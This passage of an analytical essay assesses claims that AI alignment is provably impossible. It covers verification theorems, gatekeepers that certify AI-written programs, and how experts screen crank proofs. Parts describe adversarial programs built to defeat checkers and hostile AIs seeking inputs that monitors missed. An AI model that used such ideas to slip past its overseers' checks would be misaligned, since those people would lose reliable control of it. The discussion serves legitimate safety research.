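*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a result of this kind for an AI that reads a true-or-false value for each variable in a logical formula and does harm if those values make the formula false. The AI is safe exactly when every assignment of values makes the formula true, so checking safety is at least as hard as recognizing formulas that are always true, a coNP-complete problem. One bad input proves that the AI is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast general method for proving that there are no bad inputs, and with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. How slow the best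 possible method must be depends on unproven assumptions.

Yao adds that checking stays this hard even if we tolerate a small rate of errors, but the proof covers only tolerances below the smallest possible nonzero error rate. With 100 variables, that rate is one in 2¹⁰⁰. A smaller tolerance allows no errors at all, so this is the same theorem again. Larger tolerances are much easier to check. An AI that fails on more than 1% of inputs has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. For a tolerance of one in a billion, which Yao expects society to demand of powerful systems, the same confidence takes about ten billion tests. That is a lot, but halving the tolerance only doubles the number of tests. Random tests measure only how often an AI fails on inputs like the tests, which is a serious limitation because someone looking for a bad input will not choose at random.

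Yao presents the result about checking as one of five "pillars", each of which is supposed to show on its own that alignment is impossible. Another is that safe AIs have zero volume in the space of possible AIs, so that training would almost never find one. This is false as stated. A counterexample is a network with a single unit that turns an input x between 0 and 1 into the output max(0, wx + b), where outputs above 1 count as harmful. Every choice of w and b between 0 and 0.4 is safe, because the output never exceeds 0.8, and these choices fill a square with an area of 0.16. Yao's own simulation also found that 186 of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random (0.372%) were safe, meaning they had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. Safe policies were rare in that sample, but training doesn't draw policies at random, so their rarity doesn't show that training would almost never find one.

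Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability also arises for finite machines, citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that although we can in principle check any one finite machine, no procedure can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware. This is correct, but the owner of an AI needs a guarantee only for the hardware the AI runs on, perhaps with some allowance for upgrades. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI able to modify itself might move to hardware that nobody chose in advance.

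### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita therefore has a separate theorem about self-modification, which he represents as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. No procedure can then tell, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety unchanged. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to that property. He similarly argues that an AI supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself be a general AI, and would be equally hard to check.

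He concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting guarantee. That conclusion, which would mean that a safe AI could never improve itself, does not follow from the theorem. Suppose that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 7, and that each modification adds 2 to all its answers. A program that always answers 5 is safe now but will be unsafe after the next modification, so this rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions. But a program that starts by always answering 2 will go on to answer 4, 6, 8 and so on. It never stops changing, but its answers are always even, so we can be certain that it will never answer 7, even though no procedure can predict what the rule will do to every program.

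Designers can also limit which modifications a system may make. Gumbau Mezquita grants that allowing only a small, fixed set of changes can put a system outside the theorem's scope, though the system would lose some of its capacity to improve. The theorem does not help to answer the important question of how much capacity would be lost.

### Testing without looking inside

Agarwal argues that a checker can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete checker never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable checker has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. A checker that approves everything, for instance, is complete and tractable but not sound.

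One of Agarwal's two arguments for this uses a simple family of systems. Each has a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input is above θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. Someone who tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get the same results from both, and so must either approve a misaligned system or reject an aligned one. More tests make the gaps between tested inputs smaller but never eliminate them.

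This works against a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. But Agarwal defines a checker as receiving the whole system, including its parameters, and a checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05 to be sound, complete and fast. The example therefore illustrates the limits of testing from outside but does not establish a limit on checking in general. A checker for a real network would have to read billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to read most of them for signs of misalignment. Agarwal's argument from finitely many tests leaves open whether better methods could remove this large practical obstacle.

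Agarwal also ran a small experiment that illustrates a partial guarantee. He trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or more everywhere in a square region, then checked it with a method that calculates the range of values each layer can produce. The method certified the network's behaviour on areas covering up to 49% of the region, but its results were inconclusive on areas covering 64% or more. It made no false certifications.

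### From hard to check to "not solvable"

Großmann draws a stronger conclusion from these results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026). He argues that alignment would not be solvable even if people agreed on exactly what an AI should do, citing Alfonseca and colleagues, Yao and Agarwal in support. He also cites results on the limits of filters and monitors, which inspect an AI's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs.

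Großmann calls the theorems worst-case results and grants that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. He also accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. But he denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. He thinks worst-case theorems are the right way to show this, because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones.

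But "general" means two different things here. People want a guarantee that one AI will behave well in every situation, whereas the theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every AI. The program that returns 5 is safe in every situation, although no procedure can judge every program. Großmann needs to show that the AI systems people want to deploy are among the hard cases, because the theorems prove only that some hard cases exist.

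Yao also argues that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. In his example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion decisions, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. This is a good reason to demand extremely low failure rates, but the argument depends on how often failures happen and how much damage each one does, not on undecidability.

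Yao's defence of worst-case analysis is more convincing. People use sorting methods that are slow in the worst case because the worst case rarely comes up. But an AI with bad goals might search for the situations its checkers had missed. If so, a low failure rate on random tests would be weak evidence of how it will behave.

This is a strong objection to relying on tests, but a weaker one to relying on a checker that approves only what it can verify. A hostile AI could write a program that such a checker cannot judge, but the checker would then reject it. The checker would also reject many harmless and useful programs. That may be acceptable when an AI submits small programs for approval. It is much harder to accept when the AI itself is being checked, because today's methods cannot verify any large network against a broad standard of safety, so a strict checker would reject all of them.

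In the abstract, Yao describes alignment as resting on "a fundamental logical contradiction", but in the discussion he calls the results "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists three ways forward: limiting what AI can do, accepting some risk, or finding methods that make systems safe by construction. The theorem about checking is compatible with any of these.

### What a gatekeeper can certify

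Tomás Pérez-Acle, of San Sebastián University in Chile, states his result much more cautiously. He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take as long as it needs. Pérez-Acle studies three rules, one at a time:

- A program must never perform a certain forbidden operation.
- What a program publishes must be the same whichever of two values a secret has.
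- A program must eventually answer every request.

The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. If a program performs the forbidden operation at step 500, the number 500 is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for 500 steps and see the operation happen.

Every violation of the rule about the forbidden operation has a certificate of this kind, so a gatekeeper that keeps searching will eventually detect any violation. But no rulebook can have a correct certificate for every safe program. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running M on w while searching for a certificate that "run M on w, then perform the forbidden operation" is safe. Eventually, either M would halt, or the search would find a certificate showing that it never does.

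For the other two rules, the gatekeeper can't always confirm either that a program obeys the rule or that it breaks it. For the rule about the secret, consider a program that publishes 0 if the secret has its first value. If the secret has its second value, the program runs M on w internally and publishes 0 only if M halts. If M never halts, an observer can learn the secret from whether the 0 appears, so the program breaks the rule. But the gatekeeper could confirm the violation only by confirming that M never halts. For the rule about answering, consider a program that receives requests numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. On request n, it runs M for n steps and answers unless M has halted by then. It answers every request if and only if M never halts, so the gatekeeper can't always confirm that a program obeys this rule. It can't always confirm a violation either, because a program that has not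 answered yet may still do so.

A general theorem about rules that concern only a program's visible behaviour underlies all three cases. Certificates can cover every program that obeys such a rule only if, for each one, a finite record of what it has done is enough to show that it obeys the rule, whatever it does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition. "Never" and "always eventually" rules do not, because the program's next step might break a "never" rule, and under an "always eventually" rule there is always another request to answer. Pérez-Acle suggests that people who write rules for AI should choose ones that meet the condition where possible.

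He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, no such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and perform the forbidden operation. The program therefore searches forever without doing anything forbidden, so it is safe but uncertified. It is also only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. When Pérez-Acle constructed such programs for four simple checkers, each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

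A time limit makes every one of these rules decidable. If programs can run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for T steps and see what it does. Reading the code is quicker for many programs, but not for all. A program can run the gatekeeper's checking procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicts. If the procedure finishes early enough for the program to do this, the prediction is wrong. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take nearly T steps on this program, even though the program is short. T can also be enormous, since a program with m bits of memory may run for up to 2ᵐ steps before repeating a state.

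The gatekeeper can still do a great deal without judging every program, as long as it admits every program it must admit and none that break the rules. For this it needs a list it can check that includes all the required programs and none of the rule-breaking ones. If it only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, it can do this perfectly. Linux uses a richer version of the same idea. Before it runs certain extensions in its kernel, a verifier checks them and admits only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

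### Two million random programs

Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs are unsafe. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and excluded those whose behaviour he could not determine with certainty. Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden operation. He then tried a simple test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps and permits it if it has not performed that operation by then. With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2% of those of length 24. The miss rate for length 24 fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across all lengths, the test missed two programs with 64 steps and none with 128 or more.

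For the rule about secrets, by contrast, however long the test ran, it wrongly rejected some of the programs that obeyed the rule, with an error rate of up to 0.37% at the greatest lengths. Pérez-Acle traced all the errors that remained in the longest tests to programs that published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one sequence was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

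The results were far worse against programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tested eight checking methods, each against a program that ran the method on itself and did the opposite, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The method that simulated the program for the entire time limit was right all eight times. The other seven, including simulating for half the time and searching the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

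Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. That is right for his random programs, but an AI's programs are not random, and they may be much longer than 24 instructions. How the results apply to AI depends mostly on whether the AI is trying to get past the gatekeeper, which he doesn't claim to know. He states that his theorems do not show that deployed AI systems fail, give a probability of harm, or make gatekeeping hopeless.

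### Building systems that must halt

Melo and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by building AIs with an architecture that guarantees they stop after a limited number of steps. The designers also need a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the AI always stops and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge examine every output. Both conditions are necessary. If a program always stops but accepts inputs of any length, determining whether it ever gives a bad output can still require solving the halting problem. For example, the program could give a bad output on input n exactly when a machine M halts within n steps.

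Checking every possible input to a chatbot is infeasible, since even a 100-character message typically takes up 800 bits. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge each time the AI is used. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless default. The system's outputs are then always acceptable to the judge, whatever the AI would have done.

The guarantee has several drawbacks. The judge takes time to run, and the default answers make the system less useful. A system that must stop also can't work on a task indefinitely. Melo and colleagues suggest penalizing it for running too long by more than the largest reward it could ever earn, and they accept that this would reduce its capabilities. The biggest difficulty is writing the judge. Their proof assumes that someone has already turned human values into a program that can tell good outputs from bad ones,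 which is a large part of what people mean by the alignment problem. A system that always stops can also still be unsafe, because it can do a lot of damage in a second. Melo and colleagues say plainly that halting only makes alignment decidable and does not provide it.

The guarantee is also easy to lose. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, and developers can limit how many pieces it produces. But an AI agent typically runs a model repeatedly, feeding the results of one action into the next, and the agent may never stop even if the model always does. A judge that approved each output separately has also not necessarily approved their combined effect. Melo and colleagues would put a counter on the whole loop and have it end in one of a few final states, perhaps 32, which human experts could examine one by one. That seems feasible for a system with a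 narrow job, but it is harder to imagine for an agent that runs a company's software for months, because its final states would include everything it had changed.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system restricted in this way would no longer be a general intelligence. He adds that a finite system can still be too large to check. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions and a correct move in every one, but nobody can work through them all. This is a sound objection to any plan that relies on checking every case, though not to a judge that examines only the outputs that actually occur. His objection about generality depends on his definition of AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. People have finite brains and limited lifespans and can still do the full range of human intellectual work, so an AI could presumably do it on finite hardware too. Whether it could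 do so while remaining simple enough to verify depends on its design. Melo and colleagues have not presented a design that achieves both, though Gumbau Mezquita has not proved that none can.

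## The warning signs experts use to discount such claims

Checking an argument for impossibility can take days or months, and people write such arguments faster than specialists can read them. Experts therefore often look for warning signs to decide within minutes whether to read on. These are features that are more common in wrong claims than in right ones and that a reader can see without checking the argument.

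Experts have good reason to discount such claims. Many able people have already failed to solve a famous problem, so correct solutions are rare, but there is no limit to the number of incorrect ones. A claim that no method can ever solve the problem is at least as ambitious as a claim to have solved it. An expert who rejects all such claims unread will almost always be right, but the rare correct one may matter more than all the others together.

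### Christiano on Landry's essay

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science, made this kind of judgment about Forrest Landry in an online exchange with Remmelt Ellen. Landry argues that self-maintaining machinery would eventually make the Earth unlivable for people, and Ellen had complained that AI safety researchers were dismissing this argument without really listening to it. Christiano followed the links to an essay in which Landry wrote that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible". After what he called a light reading, Christiano explained why he would not go further.

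The certainty of the wording first put Christiano off. He thought it would be exaggerated even for a claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible, although scientists built a very strong case against those over many years. Landry also called his informal argument a "proof", which Christiano said cranks always do. Landry compared his technique to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and said it also had aspects of Gödel's theorem. Christiano knew the mathematics behind both and found none of it in the essay. He considered the technical results Landry mentioned "at best an allegory" for the argument.

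The vocabulary was another obstacle. Landry said physics, mathematics and computer science form an "IM triple", a term Christiano could not find defined in the essay or through Google. It seems to come from Landry's own philosophical system, set out in his 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics*. Christiano had reached the essay through a link offered as support for the claim that safe AI is impossible, but the essay did not include the detailed argument or a reference to it.

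Christiano also objected to the reasoning itself. Landry had stressed how hard it is to predict what an AGI will do in the long run. Christiano replied that the same is true of having a child, and that there are acceptable ways to have one. Ellen answered that a child needs the same conditions as other people, while machines do well in conditions that would kill us. That difference is relevant, but it belongs to a separate part of Landry's case and does not show that an unpredictable AGI would be dangerous.

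Christiano wrote that he was "very much in the market for" an impossibility result about alignment, like those of Galois and Gödel. He expected that formalizing such an argument would be one of the most impressive projects of its kind ever, which made it less likely that Landry had done it. He concluded that the scientific community would probably consider the essay crankery, though he allowed that this might be the community's blind spot. He suggested clearer explanations as the next step.

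Landry replied, through Ellen, that conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion and that anyone who doubts this has given up the basis for knowing anything. Christiano then conceded that claiming total certainty about perpetual motion would be "a forgivable exaggeration". The concession does not help Landry much, because the evidence for conservation of energy is available to everyone and Christiano had found no comparable evidence in the essay.

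Landry added that he had chosen the provocative phrase deliberately, as "spice", to expose readers who care more about social signals than about reasoning. It is a poor filter because it drives away busy specialists who could have checked the argument and keeps readers who do not mind unexplained certainty. Landry also proposed a much harsher warning sign and applied it to Christiano. He argued that anyone who rejects a single known truth has shown that they do not care about truth, and that everyone may ignore whatever else they write.

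### The word "proof" and double standards

A commenter called Slider questioned whether calling an informal argument a "proof" is a warning sign. Slider had once thought so, but had come to believe that cranks do it no more often than other people. If so, it is not evidence that someone is a crank. Slider linked to a discussion of the essay *Proof as mere strong evidence*, in which one commenter defined a proof as a purely mechanical derivation from axioms. Another replied that almost no proof in a published mathematics paper meets this standard. Mathematicians usually give only enough detail for colleagues to see how to fill in the rest.

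Christiano agreed that people often use "proof" for an argument that they expect to be able to turn into one. But he thought Landry's essay contained nothing that a mathematician could begin to formalize. The warning sign is then the use of "proof" for a text like this, rather than the word alone. Slider may be right that cranks use the word no more often than other people do, but they probably misapply it in this way more often.

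Slider also accused Christiano of an isolated demand for rigour, which means holding one claim to a standard not applied to comparable claims. Ellen agreed and quoted Christiano's earlier remark that it "feels to me like it should be possible" to avoid egregious misalignment, which nobody had asked him to prove. Ellen also argued from precaution that those who think alignment is possible should have to prove it. Ellen has a point about what AI safety researchers accept without proof, but Christiano had presented his remark as a hunch. Landry claimed to be completely certain of his conclusion, which requires a much better argument.

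### What a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio of a warning sign is the share of wrong claims that have it divided by the share of right claims that have it. When a claim has the sign, we multiply the odds that the claim is wrong by this ratio. Slider's objection was, in effect, that the word "proof" has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

In an invented example, 1,000 people claim to have settled famous problems, and 50 of them are right. A certain warning sign appears in 60% of the wrong claims and 6% of the right ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

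| | Wrong | Right | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Claims with the sign | 570 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Claims without the sign | 380 | 47 | 11% |

The odds that a claim is wrong start at 19 to 1, and the sign raises them to 190 to 1. A claim without the sign is more likely to be right than the starting odds suggest, but it is still probably wrong. Most of the pessimism comes from the starting odds, so a reader who thinks that half of all such claims are right would see the same sign and arrive at much lower odds that the claim is wrong.

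Several signs justify less confidence than they seem to because they tend to occur together. A second sign that also had a ratio of 10 would bring the odds against a claim to 1,900 to 1 only if it appeared independently of the first. Someone who has worked alone for years may invent private terms, ignore earlier research and explain things badly, and a reader who treats these as three independent pieces of evidence counts the isolation three times.

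If checking a claim takes eight hours, the time Landry needed to explain the hashiness model, then checking all 573 claims in the table with the sign would take 4,584 hours. The reader would find three correct claims, or one for every 1,528 hours of reading, which is most of a working year.

Whether a claim with these warning signs is still worth checking depends on what it is about. In a discussion below *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), a fundraising appeal for a research programme that Ellen helped to run, one critic thought it more than 90% likely that Landry's work was crankery. Ellen asked about the remaining 5% or so, since learning that alignment cannot work would change what everyone should do. This is a sound reason for somebody to check Landry's argument, but a weaker reason for any particular researcher to do so, because it applies just as well to every other unread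 claim with equally high stakes.

The critic in that discussion also wrote that if alignment is impossible, it is probably for a totally different reason from Landry's. A warning sign is evidence that an argument fails, but a failed argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who discounts Landry's essay should therefore return to their earlier view of alignment, without becoming more confident that alignment is possible.

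### Whether experts would have dismissed Gödel

Ellen argued that researchers who judge by first impressions would have rejected Kurt Gödel as well. If he had published an outline stating that it is "100% knowable" that no formal axiomatic system can be both consistent and complete, Ellen wrote, a well-known researcher following Christiano's approach would have noticed the missing proof and the unbelievable conclusion, and denounced him as a crank. Landry added that Gödel had to construct a new language for his proof, and that modern readers would not have the patience for it.

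The events of 1930 and 1931 give this some support, but not much. Gödel was 24 when he announced his result during a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. He said that if classical mathematics is consistent, its formal system cannot prove some true statements of the same type as Goldbach's conjecture. Most of the audience showed little reaction, but John von Neumann, one of the leading mathematicians present, questioned him afterwards. On 20 November von Neumann wrote to Gödel that he had also shown that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had already found this second result, and the journal had received his paper containing it three days earlier.

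The paper appeared in 1931. Gödel had planned a sequel with a fuller proof of the result about consistency, but he never wrote it, partly because other mathematicians accepted his results so quickly. Ernst Zermelo, a founder of set theory, was one exception. He wrote to Gödel in September 1931 that the proof contained a mistake. Gödel replied with a long, patient explanation, but it did not persuade Zermelo.

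Gödel's work was at least as unfamiliar as Ellen and Landry suggest, and many of the people best able to judge it disliked its conclusion. They accepted it within months because they could check it. Gödel introduced his new language through a numbered list of 46 definitions, each built from earlier ones, ending with the definition of a provable formula. Readers did not need to study a separate philosophical system first.

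The sentence Ellen imagined Gödel writing is also false. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication has a consistent and complete set of axioms. Gödel's theorem covers only systems with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. A logician in 1930 would have been right to reject Ellen's version, and Gödel could have explained why his theorem did not cover Presburger's system.

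Paolo Ruffini would have been a better example for Ellen to use, since most of his contemporaries ignored his proof about fifth-degree equations. Warning signs do sometimes lead experts to overlook important work. But even several such cases don't show that a sign is useless, because its likelihood ratio also depends on how many wrong claims it correctly identifies.

### From "proof" to "formal reasoning"

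The dispute about the word continued in the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post about a protest group whose campaign Ellen supported. A critic wrote that the arguments Ellen endorsed had the classic signs of crankery, including a supposed full mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible, the use of Gödel's theorem and Galois theory, and an essay "inexplicably formatted as a poem".

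Ellen denied ever claiming a mathematical proof. Ellen said the comparisons with Gödel and Galois were meant to give researchers who know those theories a rough idea of the kind of reasoning involved, and the short lines were meant to make each claim easier to examine. The critic, who could not load an archived copy of the original page, accepted the point about Gödel and Galois. The denial may be accurate about Ellen's own statements, but Landry had written of "our proof" in the essay that Christiano read.

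The critic still considered nonstandard use of "proof" a strong negative signal. Ellen replied that this reaction had led them to replace the word with "formal reasoning", but maintained that a proof does not need mathematical notation. Ellen's examples were analytic philosophy and the methods engineers use to verify software and hardware.

Ellen is right about notation, since one could write Wantzel's proof about doubling the cube entirely in words. But the example of verified hardware weakens Landry's case, because engineers trust those proofs when a computer program has checked every step, whereas Ellen needed months to probe the premises and logic of Landry's argument. "Formal reasoning" is a more modest label than "proof", but it still suggests steps that other people can check, which Landry's argument lacks.

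Ellen also offered evidence in Landry's favour, asking why Anders Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute who is usually sceptical of metaphysics, had read Landry's book and invited him onto his podcast for three interviews. Such evidence is relevant, because competent people probably take more interest in right claims than in wrong ones. But Ellen had objected to judging arguments by the status of the people who dismiss them, and the same objection applies to judging them by the status of people who find them interesting.

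By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The critic wanted to stop taking claims of proof at face value from people who misuse the word "proof", but not to discard all their reasoning. Ellen accepted that someone with no time to assess an argument may rely on priors that have worked before, while leaving open that somebody else might check it. The critic then raised objections to the argument itself, including the one about factories. Ellen answered at length and later said she had received no reply.

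### Ten minutes with a manuscript

Mathematicians and computer scientists have faced this problem for much longer than AI safety researchers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, asked how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. If he was too strict, he would be remembered as the reactionary who missed a genius. If he was too lenient, he would spend his life correcting crackpots. In shortened form, his signs are:

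1. The authors did not use TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics.
2. They misunderstand the question.
3. Their approach seems to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false, which they never discuss.
4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. They retreat to phrases such as "seems to work" by the end.
6. They go straight into technicalities without a new idea.
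7. They do not build on earlier work.
8. They spend many pages on standard material.
9. They dwell on the practical or philosophical importance of the result.
10. Their techniques seem too weak for the problem.

He soon added two more warning signs. The first is that a paper doesn't explain how its approach overcomes the barriers that stopped earlier ones, and the second is that it doesn't distinguish a claim from its proof. The second resembles Christiano's complaint that Landry had stated a conclusion and alluded to limits without showing how the limits lead to the conclusion.

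Aaronson called weak techniques the slipperiest of the ten signs, but often the decisive one. He compared the situation to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but you have not crossed an ocean, so you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

Some of the signs are known to flag correct work too. Aaronson joked that checking whether a paper was written in TeX catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but he named David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, as exceptions, and a commenter added the mathematician Cliff Taubes. The sign's value also depends on what share of correct papers lack TeX, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

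Experts can also disagree about whether a sign is present. In 2002 three computer scientists published a correct proof that a fast method can always determine whether a number is prime. A commenter thought their paper would fail the tests for new ideas, earlier work and strong techniques. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in it, a reason nobody had tried that idea before, and a use of difficult results from number theory. Someone without his training could hardly have made that judgment in ten minutes.

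Two of the signs, unlike the others, can refute a claim. If a paper's conclusion contradicts a proven theorem, the paper is wrong, and Aaronson had rejected papers unread because they violated a limit he had proved. If an argument would also prove something false, it contains a mistake even if nobody has found it. This kind of check also works on Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!" and Arvan's endless alternative rules.

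### The P versus NP proof of 2010

The best-known test of such signs concerned the claim that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast. If P ≠ NP, then no fast method exists for solving some problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question is still open.

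Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, sent other researchers a 103-page manuscript on 6 August 2010 that purported to prove P ≠ NP, according to MIT News' *3 questions*. In *P ≠ NP?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) called him a respected researcher but bet that the proof was flawed. Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, praised the manuscript for being well written and for competently discussing the problem's history and difficulty. He left readers to decide whether it showed any of his ten signs.

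Aaronson had not studied the proof when he promised to pay Deolalikar $200,000 if it was right. Deolalikar would owe nothing if it was wrong. Aaronson recalled in *The ethics of scientific betting* that some people found the offer "nasty" and "elitist", but it clearly communicated his confidence that the proof was wrong. If he thought the proof had a 10% chance of being right, the promise would cost him $20,000 on average, but only $200 if he thought the chance was one in a thousand.

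Researchers who read the manuscript found fatal problems within days. Deolalikar had relied on the structure of the solution set of a problem called k-SAT. Ryan Williams and others pointed out that this structure cannot distinguish k-SAT from much easier problems. Neil Immerman separately found critical flaws in the part of the proof that used logic.

Aaronson published *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* in 2010. The first sign is that the author cannot explain why the proof fails for closely related problems that are known to be easy. He was fairly sure that this check had refuted every attempt he had seen.

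The check uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, and a typical faulty proof argues that no fast method can exist because each choice takes some time to rule out.

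But the same reasoning applies to 2SAT, which has a fast method. Each condition in 2SAT offers only two alternatives, so "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. A program can follow these implications from one variable to the next. The conditions conflict exactly when, for some variable, assuming that it is true forces it to be false and assuming that it is false forces it to be true. With 100 variables, the program therefore has to check only 100 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A reviewer who commented on the 2008 list once pointed this out to an author, who replied that his key step did not apply to 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast method. This reply only restated the problem, because he needed to identify what in his proof made the difference.

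The other signs from 2010 include proving no weaker results along the way, failing to account for limits that researchers have already proved, and lacking a clear overview. Aaronson also listed early philosophical remarks, profuse thanks, and reliance on descriptive complexity, which describes problems by the logic needed to state them. He had guessed that Deolalikar had misapplied results from that field. The guess was correct, though he admitted that it took embarrassingly little understanding.

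Albert Atserias commented on the post that the sign about descriptive complexity was unfair to the field. Aaronson agreed and compared it to profiling airport passengers, which may work better than chance but also stops innocent people. He still thought that, combined with other signs, it lowered the odds that a proof was correct. When another commenter asked which earlier failures he had in mind, he remembered one clearly and admitted that he might be "multiplying a single example". Even an expert's sense of how often a sign accompanies mistakes may rest on very few cases.

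Deolalikar's manuscript is also weak evidence that the eight signs work, because Aaronson wrote the list after the proof had failed and took several of the signs from it. His bet is better evidence because he made it before the proof failed. But its outcome mostly confirmed that claimed proofs of P ≠ NP are very likely to be wrong, which someone could have predicted without seeing the manuscript.

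Neither the bet nor the list gave Deolalikar a reason to change his mind. To refute him, someone had to read the proof and find the mistakes. Researchers did so, but a year later Lipton (2011) reported in *Deolalikar's Claim* that Deolalikar still believed he had a proof and that referees at a journal were checking it. Aaronson thanked the researchers who had read the proof but doubted that they could do such work several times a year.

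### Signs for people who cannot check

Aaronson returned to his list in 2026 to discuss the "JVG algorithm", which its authors named after themselves. They presented it as a huge improvement on Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers that could break the widely used RSA encryption. In *The "JVG algorithm" is crap*, Aaronson first gave the technical refutation. Shor's algorithm computes the remainder of xʳ divided by N for a vast range of values of r at once. The JVG authors proposed computing these remainders on an ordinary computer and loading them into the quantum one. For RSA numbers of 2,048 binary digits, there are at least 2²⁰⁴⁸ such values, so both steps would take impossibly long.

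He then described two signs that could have made people suspicious even if they knew nothing about quantum algorithms. The authors had posted the paper on Preprints.org instead of arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, and he suggested adding this to his ten signs. Clickbait sites had also spread the claim widely, while reputable science news outlets had ignored it.

A commenter, Alison Miller, warned that treating a paper's absence from arXiv as a warning sign could soon mislead people. arXiv had begun to require a primary version in English, and some mathematicians were looking for alternatives. One was HAL, where French academics have to post their work and where many good papers already appear. If more mathematicians move, a larger share of correct papers will be posted outside arXiv, and the sign's likelihood ratio will fall.

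Warning signs in a paper's presentation also become less useful when authors can easily remove them. Learning TeX took some effort in 2008, but a chatbot can now typeset a manuscript in minutes and remove its private jargon and boasting. This change most affects readers who cannot check an argument, since they depend most on such signs. The 2SAT test is much harder to evade, because an author whose argument applies equally to 2SAT has to change the argument. However, only someone who can follow the proof can apply the test.

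## Whether the premises of a proof fit the world

A proof can be free of mistakes and still not settle the question people care about, because one of its premises may not hold in that case. Wantzel's theorem about doubling the cube avoids this problem because geometers chose the rules for ruler and compass themselves, but physicists can't choose the rules of nature. Physicists have proved many impossibility theorems, called no-go theorems, and at least twice in the twentieth century they largely abandoned an idea because of a theorem that did not rule it out.

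### Von Neumann's premise about averages

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. For example, it may give each photon a 75% chance of passing through a polarizing filter but not predict which photons will pass. A coin toss is also hard to predict, but only because we haven't measured the force of the toss and the other details that decide the result. Some physicists suspected that quantum systems also have unmeasured details, called hidden variables, that determine every outcome.

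In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many readers took to rule out hidden variables. He considered large collections of systems and the average result of measuring each quantity on them. If hidden variables exist, we could in principle sort a collection into groups whose members have identical hidden variables. Each group's members would all give the same result for any given measurement, so the group's average would be that result. Von Neumann proved from four premises that no such groups can exist.

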